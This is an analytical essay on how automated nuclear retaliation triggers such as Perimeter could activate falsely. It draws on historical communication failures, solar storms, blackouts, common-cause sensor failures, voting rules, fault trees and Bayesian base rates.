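Before dawn on 24 November 1961, lights on a board at Strategic Air Command headquarters near Omaha showed that something was wrong with the radars that watched the Arctic for Soviet missiles. Officers at the command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, tried to call air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead as well.

*4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a newspaper report from the following spring, described their reasoning. Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. Intelligence had found no Soviet preparations for a strike, and duplicate circuits made a simultaneous loss of contact impossible in theory. General Thomas Power, the commander, did not wait for an explanation and ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway and prepare to take off. Contact returned after just over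 four minutes.

The duplicate circuits did exist, and Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes two routes from the radar station at Thule in Greenland. One ran through an undersea cable to Newfoundland and then across the eastern and southern United States. The other, in full operation for only ten weeks, went by radio to Baffin Island and Labrador and then overland. The station in Alaska had two more. But all four ended in Colorado Springs, which passed the information on to Omaha.

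According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the failure of a single AT&T switch in Colorado had cut off both the radars and the hotline between the two headquarters. AT&T had assured the government that these links had redundant circuits, but they did not. Some later accounts exaggerate the failure. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, for example, includes a radar station at Fylingdales in England among those cut off, but that station did not start operating until September 1963.

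Power's officers had no report of an explosion, but they inferred one from the silence because they reasoned that an enemy would destroy the radars first. The inference was less dangerous than it would be in a retaliation system, partly because bombers could wait on a runway and, even after take-off, would have turned back unless they received a further order. A bomber circling over Thule also reached the station by radio, on a channel that did not pass through Colorado, and found it intact. People in a sealed bunker might have no such channel, and they could not recall a missile.

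### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 the Sun gave off one of the strongest radio bursts of the twentieth century. It overwhelmed the American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, which all had the Sun in view. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues report in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* that commanders took the interference for jamming, which they regarded as a possible act of war. Strategic Air Command prepared aircraft for launch.

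Air Force forecasters, who had begun monitoring the Sun only a few years earlier, worked out that it was the likely cause. They persuaded the air defence command, and the bombers stayed on the ground. It was close, because the air defence command and Strategic Air Command were sending Washington different messages. Knipp told CBS News that the forecasters were still trying to convince the chain of command while Strategic Air Command was readying more aircraft.

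The storm is very well documented because observatories in several countries recorded it, but the evidence for the alert is weaker. Official histories mention a "near incident" without describing it, and Knipp and colleagues rely partly on the memories of group members who were there.

The storm also disrupted communications. X-rays from the Sun, which arrived with the radio burst, blocked long-distance radio on the daylit side of the Earth. Solar protons began to reach the polar regions within hours and caused radio outages there for more than a week. Strategic Air Command relied mainly on the affected frequencies to reach bombers in flight, and it trained crews to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall. If the bombers had taken off with orders to attack, the storm that caused the alarm could also have prevented their recall.

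Distance between stations gave no protection here, because the same cause affected all of them. Different kinds of equipment would have helped more, since a buried cable doesn't depend on the upper atmosphere. A system that monitored both cable and radio would probably have kept at least one link. A waiting period of about an hour would have ended before the polar outages did.

### Fifty missiles that did not answer

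On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles. Their squadron had five underground launch centres, which took turns to query each missile about its condition. One centre "didn't wait to take its turn", an Air Force spokesman said in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Its messages collided with those from the other centres, and Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie channel.

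The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a circuit card badly installed during routine maintenance. The Air Force denied that communications had failed outright, and said that an airborne launch centre could have taken over. Blair, a former missile launch officer, was more worried about an unauthorised launch attempt, which the launch centres could not have detected or cancelled for most of an hour.

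The lines in Wyoming were live but carried so much traffic that nobody could use them. Equipment that looked only for electrical activity would have registered a healthy connection, while a heartbeat rule would have registered silence, and neither would have identified the cause. Security teams needed several hours to inspect all 50 missile sites in person, much longer than any trigger could allow.

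### Power cuts

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal was the largest recent test of what happens to communications when the power fails. Voltage rose too fast, power stations disconnected one after another, and the grid collapsed, according to the European network operators' association, ENTSO-E (2026). The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring the supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

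The telephones failed more slowly. Mobile base stations in Portugal have batteries that last two to eight hours, and the most important sites have generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, found that good backup power greatly reduced the disruption for one Portuguese operator, while service collapsed for another that had little. The emergency number 112 was hard to reach from fixed lines but worked where at least one mobile network survived, according to the regulator's findings, reported in Lusa's *Portugal* (2025).

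Hardened military links should survive such a blackout, because a protected command post has its own generators and fuel, and its cables don't depend on the public telephone exchanges. The 1961 failure is a reason for caution, because the American warning network turned out to depend on a commercial switch that the military thought it could bypass. A military link can also run through an unattended relay station whose battery nobody has tested recently.

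Even when the military line works, someone has to be there to answer it. A deputy minister who survives an attack on the capital may need the civilian mobile network to learn that he is in charge, and public roads to reach the command post. A power cut could therefore prevent a surviving government from replying, and any system that requires a human reply would count it as dead.

Software problems can also cut communications without a loss of power. Three weeks after the blackout, a network update cut mobile service across Spain and put the emergency number 112 out of action in some regions, according to ITPro's *Telefónica resolves Spanish mobile network outage*.

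### Conventional attack

Conventional bombs and missiles can kill leaders, wreck command posts and disable warning radars. On 13 June 2025, Israel killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces and the commander of its Revolutionary Guards in the opening hours of an air campaign. Iran named successors the same day and fired missiles at Israel that night. The attack killed much of the senior command, but the command could still communicate, so a system that waited for communications to fail might not have detected anything.

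A more thorough conventional attack could silence a government completely. Under Yarynich's rule, Perimeter would still do nothing, because no nuclear weapon would have exploded. Its ability to distinguish such an attack from a nuclear one depends on which sensor readings it requires. The largest American bunker-busting bomb weighs about 13 tonnes, and one that struck close to a seismometer and a pressure gauge would disturb both. Its pressure pulse would last only a few hundredths of a second, and it would produce no double flash or burst of gamma rays. A rule that required a longer pulse, a double flash or a gamma-ray burst would exclude the bomb, but a rule based on shock and peak pressure alone might not.

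A government that fears a conventional decapitating strike may want a system that responds to one. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after an attack on state or military sites if their loss would disrupt its nuclear response, and it did not limit this to nuclear attacks. The 2024 revision kept the clause. To automate this policy, designers would have to weaken or drop the explosion condition. The system would then rely mainly on silence, and any of the causes of silence described above could lead to nuclear war. No published account suggests that Russia has done this.

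Conventional war can cause false activation even if the system still requires a nuclear explosion. Leaders may arm the system because a war has begun, while attacks on cables, radio masts and headquarters keep cutting the lines it monitors. Two of the conditions for activation may then be met for hours at a time, leaving only the explosion. If the war keeps all the lines down for a fifth of the time, a nuclear explosion on national territory will have a one in five chance of passing authority to the bunker at once. The explosion could be an accident at a bombed weapons depot, or a single small weapon that an enemy used against a front-line base. The leaders might be alive in a shelter, unable to communicate until a cable is repaired.

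An attacker could try to avoid this by leaving nuclear command systems alone. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that this is difficult because many warning and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect a nuclear attack but also help defend against conventional missiles. An enemy might attack them to win a conventional battle, and the United States might conclude that the enemy was preparing to use nuclear weapons. Acton called this misinterpreted warning. He also wrote that, even without a misunderstanding, a country that is losing its warning systems may decide to strike the enemy's nuclear forces while it can still limit the damage to itself.

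Acton was writing about decisions by living leaders. In an automated retaliation system, the misreading is built into the rule, because a line that carries both nuclear and conventional traffic goes silent whichever kind the attacker meant to stop.

Ukraine's attacks on Russian warning radars in May 2024 showed that even American and Ukrainian officials can disagree about what an installation is for. Drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later another drone attacked a station near Orsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. An American official told *The Washington Post* that the stations had played no part in the war. A Ukrainian official told the newspaper that Russia used them to watch for Ukrainian drones and missiles.

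Russia did not answer either attack with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that states don't escalate automatically when they lose part of their warning network. But the leaders in Moscow were in no personal danger, could discuss the damage with their generals, and knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. The same attacks during a crisis with the United States would have been harder to interpret, and a leader who could no longer rely on radar would have had a stronger reason to arm a system that waits for explosions.

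A war between Russia and NATO would probably involve attacks on command systems from the start. According to Barrett, standard American air doctrine calls for early strikes on air defences and important command and control centres. In one of his scenarios, an accidental collision between Norwegian and Russian naval vessels in the Arctic leads to fighting that spreads to Ukraine. NATO aircraft bomb Russian command centres in the region to dislodge Russian troops. NATO's planners have not foreseen that Russian leaders would see the bombing as an attempt to take away their option of using short-range nuclear weapons. The Russian leaders treat it as grounds for a nuclear response.

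False activations may be rarer than this suggests. The lines to a reserve command post are probably among the best protected in the country, and leaders at war can add channels, move to shelters or switch the system off. It is also unlikely that many nuclear weapons would explode on Russian soil in a war that was still conventional. These arguments mainly concern how often the danger would arise, and the dead-line condition would still offer little protection when it did.

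### Cyberattack and overloaded lines

Hackers could cut a link without leaving any damage for a survivor to inspect. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses that nuclear command networks are hard to break into remotely, but thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to do it. Intruders might disable the sensors or the launch commands, or accidentally set off a response because they misunderstood the system.

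Networks that are physically separated from the internet can still be breached. Barrett recounts that in 2008 a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military networks through an infected flash drive in a laptop.

Cyberattacks are especially confusing because attackers have to conceal an intrusion, or the victim would repair the weakness. An officer whose line goes dead therefore cannot expect anyone to admit responsibility, and may not learn for months whether the cause was an enemy or a bad circuit card. The Soviets had specific grounds for suspicion because Warsaw Pact spies had discovered Canopy Wing, which Lindsay describes as an American Cold War programme to disrupt Soviet military command with electronic attacks.

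A crisis can also overload communications even when nobody attacks them. President George W. Bush spent much of the morning of 11 September 2001 aboard Air Force One. He later told the 9/11 Commission that he could not reach key officials for a time, and that his line to the White House shelter kept cutting off. The United States had spent decades preparing the president's communications for nuclear war, and nobody had attacked them.

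### How long to wait

While a line is still open, Perimeter waits a reported 15 to 60 minutes and then shuts down. A designer could also require a line to stay dead for some time before the silence counts. Lengthening that required silence screens out unrelated faults, which a longer wait before shutdown does not do.

Suppose that over ten years, all the monitored lines fail together 100 times while the leaders are alive and well:

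| Length of outage | Number of outages | Total time without contact |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 40 | 20 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 25 | 1¼ hours |
| 10 minutes | 15 | 2½ hours |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 6 hours |
| 3 hours | 6 | 18 hours |
| 1 day | 2 | 48 hours |

These figures are invented because no nuclear state has published such a record. They follow a common pattern in which most failures are short and a few are very long. The 1961 failure would fall near the second row and the 2010 failure near the fourth.

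Now suppose that something falsely sets off the explosion sensors at a random moment while the system is armed. The lines are down for 76 of the 87,660 hours in ten years, so the chance that they are already dead is about 1 in 1,150. An outage may also begin during the wait before shutdown. The chance of that is about 1 in 3,500 for a 15-minute wait and 1 in 880 for a 60-minute wait. The table adds the two possibilities together, and its last two rows count silence only from the moment of the supposed explosion:

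| Wait before shutdown | Silence required | Outages long enough to count | Chance that an outage completes a false activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | None | 100 | 1 in 870 |
| 60 minutes | None | 100 | 1 in 500 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 8 | 1 in 1,500 |

Lengthening the wait before shutdown from 15 to 60 minutes raises the risk by about three-quarters. Requiring 15 minutes of silence excludes 80 of the 100 outages but lowers the risk by less than a third, because a random moment is far more likely to fall in a long outage than in a short one. The two day-long failures account for nearly two-thirds of all the time without contact, and preventing them would cut the risk almost in half even if no minimum silence were required. Better repair crews and truly separate cables may therefore reduce the risk more than requiring a longer silence.

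The result changes if nuclear explosions continue while the leaders survive, as might happen in a limited nuclear war. The explosion condition then stays satisfied, so every outage can cause a false activation. Requiring 15 minutes of silence would prevent 80% of these false activations, and requiring 60 minutes would prevent 92%.

After a real decapitation, the enemy can use the required period of silence to destroy what is left. A missile from a silo in the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. An attacker could hit Moscow from the sea and have the main attack land before the required silence had ended. If each quarter of an hour brings a 5 percent chance of losing the bunker, its command missiles or the links between them, a 15-minute silence would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a missed activation. A 60-minute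 silence would add about 19 points, since 1 − 0.95⁴ is about 0.19.

A long required silence is also easier to defeat on purpose. An enemy who controlled one surviving line could send a brief signal every 50 minutes and restart the clock each time. Codes would make this harder, but they would have the same drawback as they do for a restored link. Without such interference, a required silence of an hour would give survivors a fair chance to find a working telephone. Even in peacetime, the crews in Wyoming needed 45 minutes to isolate their fault.

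## Combining indicators, and failures with a common cause

A multi-sensor trigger's main defence against false activation by earthquakes, meteors, depot explosions and power cuts is to join its indicators with AND, so that it activates only when all of them are positive. Each indicator will sometimes be wrong, but all of them will rarely be wrong at once, so the combined rule could be far more reliable than any single indicator.

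Engineers have relied on this reasoning since the 1950s. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting the majority answer. If each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that two particular machines both fail is 1 in 100 million. That figure is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one machine's failure does not make the other's more likely.

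### How often independent faults coincide

Suppose a system registers a false explosion *a* times a year, and each one counts for *s* years. It also loses all contact with living leaders *b* times a year, for *t* years each time. An outage can begin while a false explosion still counts, which happens about *b* × *as* times a year. A false explosion can also arrive during an outage, which happens about *a* × *bt* times a year. Adding the two gives:

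**false coincidences per year ≈ ab(s + t)**

The formula works when both faults are present for only a small part of the year. A ground shock lasts seconds, but under Yarynich's rule it counts until the waiting period ends, so *s* is the length of that period.

Suppose there are one false explosion signal and ten outages a year, each lasting an hour. An hour is 1/8,766 of a year, so the formula gives 1 × 10 × 2/8,766, or about 0.0023 false coincidences a year. That is one in about 440 years if the system is armed all the time. If it is armed 1 percent of the time, and the faults are no more common during that time, the interval grows to about 44,000 years.

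A third independent indicator makes the result look even better. If a light sensor also gives ten false signals a year, each counting for an hour, false signals from all three indicators would coincide about once in 250,000 years.

As alarms become more common, overlaps between them increase even faster. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, report that between 1977 and 1983 American officers held from 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year, which are calls to assess a possible threat. The paper assumes that one typically takes about three and a half minutes to resolve. If alarms came at random, a new one would begin before the last was resolved about once in 80 years at the lower rate. At the higher rate, about six times as many alarms would produce about 35 times as many overlaps, or more than one every three years.

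### When one event causes both signals

Now let 1 percent of the false explosion signals come from events that also cut communications, such as a depot explosion that severs a nearby cable. This alone gives 0.01 false coincidences a year, over four times as many as chance does. The other inputs in this table are the same as before:

| False explosion signals that also cut communications | False coincidences per year | Average interval |
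|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0023 | 440 years |
| 0.1% | 0.0033 | 300 years |
| 1% | 0.012 | 80 years |
| 10% | 0.10 | 10 years |

These inputs are invented, but the table shows that the most important number is the share of false explosion signals whose cause also sets off other indicators. If that share is 1 percent, halving the number of ordinary outages would reduce false coincidences by only about 9 percent. Shared causes also remove most of the benefit of a third indicator. If one false explosion signal in 1,000 comes from an event that sets off all three indicators, they will be wrong together once in 1,000 years instead of once in 250,000.

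Aviation has had several failures with a common cause. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost power in all four engines. According to Downer, the industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. Seven years later, shrapnel from an exploding engine cut all three hydraulic systems on a DC-10. Both aircraft had good parts and real backups, but a single event disabled all of them.

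Using different kinds of sensor helps against some common causes. For example, a light or neutron detector would not confirm a depot explosion as nuclear. But a terrorist's nuclear bomb would set off every kind of sensor and might also cut the communication lines.

A crisis can itself act as a common cause of false alarms, because people hurry, improvise and look harder for signs of attack. On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the American military headquarters in Europe received four alarming reports in one night, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. They described unidentified aircraft over Turkey, which turned out to be swans; 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, which were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president; a British bomber shot down, which had actually come down because of a mechanical fault; and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles, which was on a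 scheduled exercise.

On 28 October 1962, in the last hours of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They reported a missile about to hit Florida. Overlapping radars that should have exposed the error were not working, and the office that normally announced satellite passes had been given other duties because of the crisis. The alarm ended when no explosion followed.

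### Voting rules

A designer can require a certain number of indicators, such as two out of three, instead of all of them. Suppose each of three explosion sensors has a 1 percent chance of a false signal during a crisis and a 90 percent chance of registering a real attack. In the "common cause" columns, a single event also falsely sets off all three sensors in one crisis in 1,000, and one real attack in five destroys all three before they can report.

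| Sensors required | False signal, independent faults | False signal, common cause added | Missed attack, independent faults | Missed attack, common cause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.13% | 2.8% | 22% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 27% | 42% |

Requiring signals from all three sensors, instead of at least two, cuts false signals by a factor of 300 if the faults are independent. If some faults have a common cause, it cuts false signals by only about a quarter and nearly doubles missed attacks, so two out of three is the better rule on these figures. Because voting cannot recover reports that never arrive, no rule in the table can bring missed attacks below 20 percent.

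A silent sensor poses the same problem as the yellow lights of the Bomb Alarm System, but voting offers another solution, which is to leave the sensor out of the count. Damage to the network then does not make the rule harder to satisfy, but faults can loosen it. If two of the three sensors fail and the system relies on the remaining one, the chance of a false signal returns to 1 percent.

Spreading the sensors out protects against false alarms with local causes. A saboteur's charge or a burning depot might affect one station but not another 50 kilometres away. But the stations must be far enough apart that the false cause doesn't reach two of them, and close enough together that two can register the same warhead. No spacing meets both requirements for every indicator. Detectors of prompt radiation work only within a few kilometres, while a large meteor can break windows across a region.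 Stations far apart may also send their reports through one exchange, as the American warning radars did in 1961.

The equipment that counts the votes is another shared part. Downer quotes a warning in a 1993 report to the American aviation regulator that some core mechanisms in fault-tolerant systems "just have to work correctly". Duplicating the vote counter does not solve the problem, because something must then choose between the two counters. In June 1980 a single faulty chip put random numbers of Soviet missiles on displays at several American command posts, and bomber crews started their engines. The United States normally looked for confirmation from both satellites and radars, a practice called dual phenomenology, but Barrett points out that this cannot screen out a fault that arises outside both systems.

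### NORAD's three sources

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, used a form of two-out-of-three voting. According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, it gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which is the general assessment of how likely an attack is. If any two indicated an attack, NORAD could judge with high confidence that one was under way.

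In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so one false alarm from either kind of sensor would satisfy the two-out-of-three rule. If each of the three sources had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm during the crisis, the rule would give a risk of false activation of about 0.03 percent. With strategic intelligence already positive, the risk would be about 2 percent, some 67 times higher, and it would stay at that level for as long as the crisis lasted. American forces spent 30 days at raised alert during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

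Blair adds that NORAD worried about sabotage and jamming, and regarded an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. A broken radar could then have counted as the second indication of attack without detecting anything. NORAD had a reason for this policy, since an enemy might well blind the radars first. But the policy combined two weak forms of evidence, and a crisis that led crews to run equipment harder or skip maintenance could have produced both.

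Russian practice may loosen similarly. According to the book edited by Podvig, which Barrett and colleagues also quote, satellites may be less important once forces are on high alert. It adds that the system can issue a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, although the criteria may then be stricter and the tracking time longer.

People at NORAD still had to make the assessment, and no Soviet or Russian source describes Perimeter as using strategic intelligence as one of its trigger conditions. Perimeter's nearest equivalent to that intelligence is the decision to arm the system. A crisis satisfies that condition in advance, leaving only the remaining conditions to protect against false activation.

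### Twenty-seven programs for one decision

Physically independent sensors may still feed software that contains the same errors. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. The task resembled a retaliation trigger. Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

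Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program without discussing the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran the versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

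Some of the shared errors were simple. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Neither mistake came from the specification. Different programmers made mistakes in the same parts of the problem because those parts were harder.

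The published counts also allow an estimate of how much voting would have helped:

| Arrangement | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| An average single program | About 700 |
| Two or more of three randomly chosen programs, as observed | About 37 |
| The same, if failures had been independent | About 1 |

Voting would have made the system roughly 19 times better, a worthwhile improvement. But a designer who assumed the indicators failed independently would have expected it to be more than 600 times better, and might have armed the system for that reason.

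Most of the programmers were students with little professional experience, and the programs were short. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications and did not show the method to be useless. Some of the method's advocates still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) attributes a recent revival of interest in the method to language models, which make extra versions cheap to produce. The lower cost does not make the versions more useful if they contain the same mistakes.

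For a retaliation trigger, the specification is an even more serious common cause of failure. Twenty-seven programs that followed it without error would all pass launch authority after a terrorist bombing in Moscow if the specification required it.

### Barrett's fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome and works down to the events that could produce it. An AND gate needs all the events below it, and an OR gate needs only one. Barrett drew such a tree for a mistaken Russian launch through Perimeter:

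1. **Mistaken launch (AND).** A working Perimeter exists, Russian leaders perceive a crisis or are fighting a conventional war, they activate the system, it registers false signs of an American nuclear attack, and its operator lets the launch proceed.
2. **False signs of attack (AND).** There is an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow, and nuclear command communications fail at about the same time.
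3. **Communications failure (AND).** A cyberattack, a crime or a technical accident cuts the links, and the timing is close to that of the apparent explosion.
4. **Apparent explosion (OR).** The cause is either a meteor or a nuclear terrorist attack.
5. **Meteor (AND).** A meteor strikes near Moscow, and its effects resemble those of an American attack.
6. **Terrorist attack (AND).** Terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Moscow, and the effects resemble those of an American attack.

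The tree makes a false launch look like a long chain of unlikely events. The top gate alone requires five conditions, and a peacetime fault does nothing if nobody has activated the system. These requirements do protect against a false launch. Barrett does not assign probabilities to the events, but anyone who did and multiplied them would get a very small number.

The third gate assumes that communications fail independently of whatever sets off the sensors, but in Barrett's written scenario the terrorist bomb does both. With the outage figures used earlier, an unrelated failure would coincide with the bomb only about once in 440 times. If the bomb itself had an even chance of cutting the links, multiplying the probabilities along the tree would understate the probability of this route to a false launch by a factor of about 220.

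An extra OR gate would fix this by allowing communications to fail either independently or because of the explosion. The tree would also need branches for an accident with one of Russia's own weapons and for an attack by a third country. Barrett discusses both in the text but leaves them out of the diagram.

Other dependencies are harder to show in a fault tree. The crisis that leads leaders to activate the system also overloads its channels and attracts cyberattacks, so the probabilities under the top gate rise together. The operator is supposed to be a separate check, but his console shows little beyond the two signals that the tree already counts. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, whom Downer quotes, argues that fault trees cannot fully describe major accidents, because these usually combine many factors with no obvious connection. A tree is still useful for finding which events an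 analyst has assumed to be independent.

### The bomber over Thule

In the 1960s the United States had three ways to learn whether its missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, had come under attack: a direct link to the base, the Bomb Alarm System, and a B-52 bomber that circled overhead and could relay messages by radio. According to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland* (2026), the bomber was there so its crew could tell a communications fault from a nuclear war. The arrangement had proved useful in the communications failure of November 1961.

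On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a crew member had placed near a heating vent caught fire. The crew bailed out, and six of the seven survived. The aircraft, which was carrying four thermonuclear weapons with yields of up to 1.45 megatons, flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice about 11 kilometres away. The weapons' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

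Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, analysed the accident in his 1993 book on nuclear safety. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows his research, if there had been a nuclear explosion, commanders in the United States would have seen the bomb alarm turn red and lost both the direct link and contact with the bomber. These three channels were meant to check one another, but all would have indicated an attack on Thule. Commanders would have had little reason to suspect an accident, because the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flights near the base.

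Here the safeguard itself would have been the common cause, because the bomber sent to prevent a false alarm carried weapons that could have produced a very convincing one.

The danger depended on whether those weapons could explode by accident. Designers try to make a weapon "one-point safe", so that a detonation starting at any single point in its conventional explosive produces almost no nuclear yield. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reports that nobody could guarantee the weapons at Thule were one-point safe. But Leveson (2020), one of the two researchers behind the programming experiment, notes that no nuclear explosion occurred there or in several similar accidents. She credits simple mechanical safeguards that isolated the weapon or made it inoperable.

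An explosion at Thule would not necessarily have led to war. Warning radars in Alaska and England would have reported no missiles, and the president could have waited for a second explosion. But officers at Strategic Air Command in 1961 had reasoned that an enemy would destroy the radars first, and a red light would have fitted that theory. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) includes Thule among 60 historical incidents but does not estimate how close any of them came to war, because experts interpret the same history so differently.

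### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

Sagan's analysis builds on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. *Normal Accidents* describes how small failures can combine to defeat safeguards and confuse operators. Adding another safeguard also adds parts, which create new ways for the system to fail.

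*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites an accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Downer shows how backups can increase risk with a simple calculation about an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent. With four, losing every engine becomes very unlikely, but there are more engines that could explode, and the chance of disaster rises to about 3.9 percent. A sensor network has the same weakness if one malfunctioning station can corrupt the data from the rest.

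*The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan's 2004 article about guards at nuclear plants, identifies three ways redundancy can backfire. An added component can create a common failure, people may neglect a task because they expect others to do it, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security force and found support for two of these ideas, including the common failure.

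The temptation to take more risks could matter a great deal for a retaliation system. If new sensors make false activation a tenth as likely per day, but leaders then keep the system armed for ten times as many days, the total risk of false activation stays about the same.

High-reliability theory is more hopeful. Its supporters studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. According to Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), they concluded that several independent channels for communication and decisions can make the whole organisation highly reliable. They also credit training, a strong safety culture and learning from near misses. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn makes a narrower reply to Sagan, saying that the arguments against redundancy prove that designers should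 think carefully about it but do not prove that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit.

Independent channels have also helped to catch false alarms in missile warning. In November 1979 an exercise tape caused screens at four American command centres to show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with radars and satellites and called off the alert within six minutes. The check worked because the tape had not affected those sensors and because the officers had time to consult them.

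Dulac and colleagues criticise both theories. They argue that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are safe partly because they are loosely coupled. A controller keeps aircraft well apart, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. An armed retaliation system has much less slack, since nobody can recall a missile. Its crews also cannot learn from thousands of real attacks as carrier crews learn from thousands of landings. High-reliability theory therefore gives less reason to trust a retaliation trigger than to trust the organisations on which the theory was based.

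They object that Perrow considered hardly any remedy except redundancy. Engineers can also simplify a design, separate its parts or remove the hazard altogether. For a retaliation trigger, this could mean keeping munitions away from sensor stations and routing communication lines away from likely targets. The United States did something similar after the Thule crash, when it stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert. An unarmed aircraft could have watched the base just as well, and its crash could not have looked like a nuclear attack.

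## How likely a triggered system is to be right

The likelihood that an activation is real depends on how often real attacks happen (the base rate) as well as how often the system activates falsely. If a system activates falsely on one in every thousand days it is armed, and real decapitating attacks happen on one in every ten thousand, most of its activations will be false, even if it never misses an attack.

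### Bayes' theorem applied to a trigger

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the chance that a triggered system is right. That chance equals the probability of a correct activation divided by the probability of any activation at all. For one armed day:

**P(A | T) = P(T | A) × P(A) / [P(T | A) × P(A) + P(T | not A) × P(not A)]**

A is a real decapitating attack, T is an activation, and the vertical bar means "given". P(A) is the base rate, P(T | A) is the share of real attacks that activate the system, and P(T | not A) is the chance of a false activation on a day without an attack.

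Suppose the chance of a real attack on an armed day is 1 in 10,000, the system catches 90 percent of such attacks, and the chance of a false activation is 1 in 1,000:

**P(A | T) = 0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.08**

When the system activates, it is right about 8 percent of the time. In 100,000 armed days, there would be 10 real attacks and about 100 false activations. The system would detect 9 of the attacks, so 9 of its roughly 109 activations would be correct.

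The figure is low because attacks are rare. The system stays silent on 99.9 percent of the days without an attack, but there are 9,999 such days for every day with one, so even an error rate of 0.1 percent produces more false activations than real ones. An activation still raises the estimated probability of an attack from 0.01 percent to 8 percent. Anyone with time to investigate should take that very seriously, but a launch leaves no time to investigate.

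### Which input matters most

Each row of this table changes one number in the example:

| Change | Chance that a triggered system is right |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| System catches 99% of attacks | 9% |
| System catches 45% of attacks | 4% |
| False activation on 1 armed day in 10,000 | 47% |
| False activation on 1 armed day in 100,000 | 90% |
| Real attack on 1 armed day in 1,000 | 47% |
| Real attack on 1 armed day in 100,000 | 0.9% |

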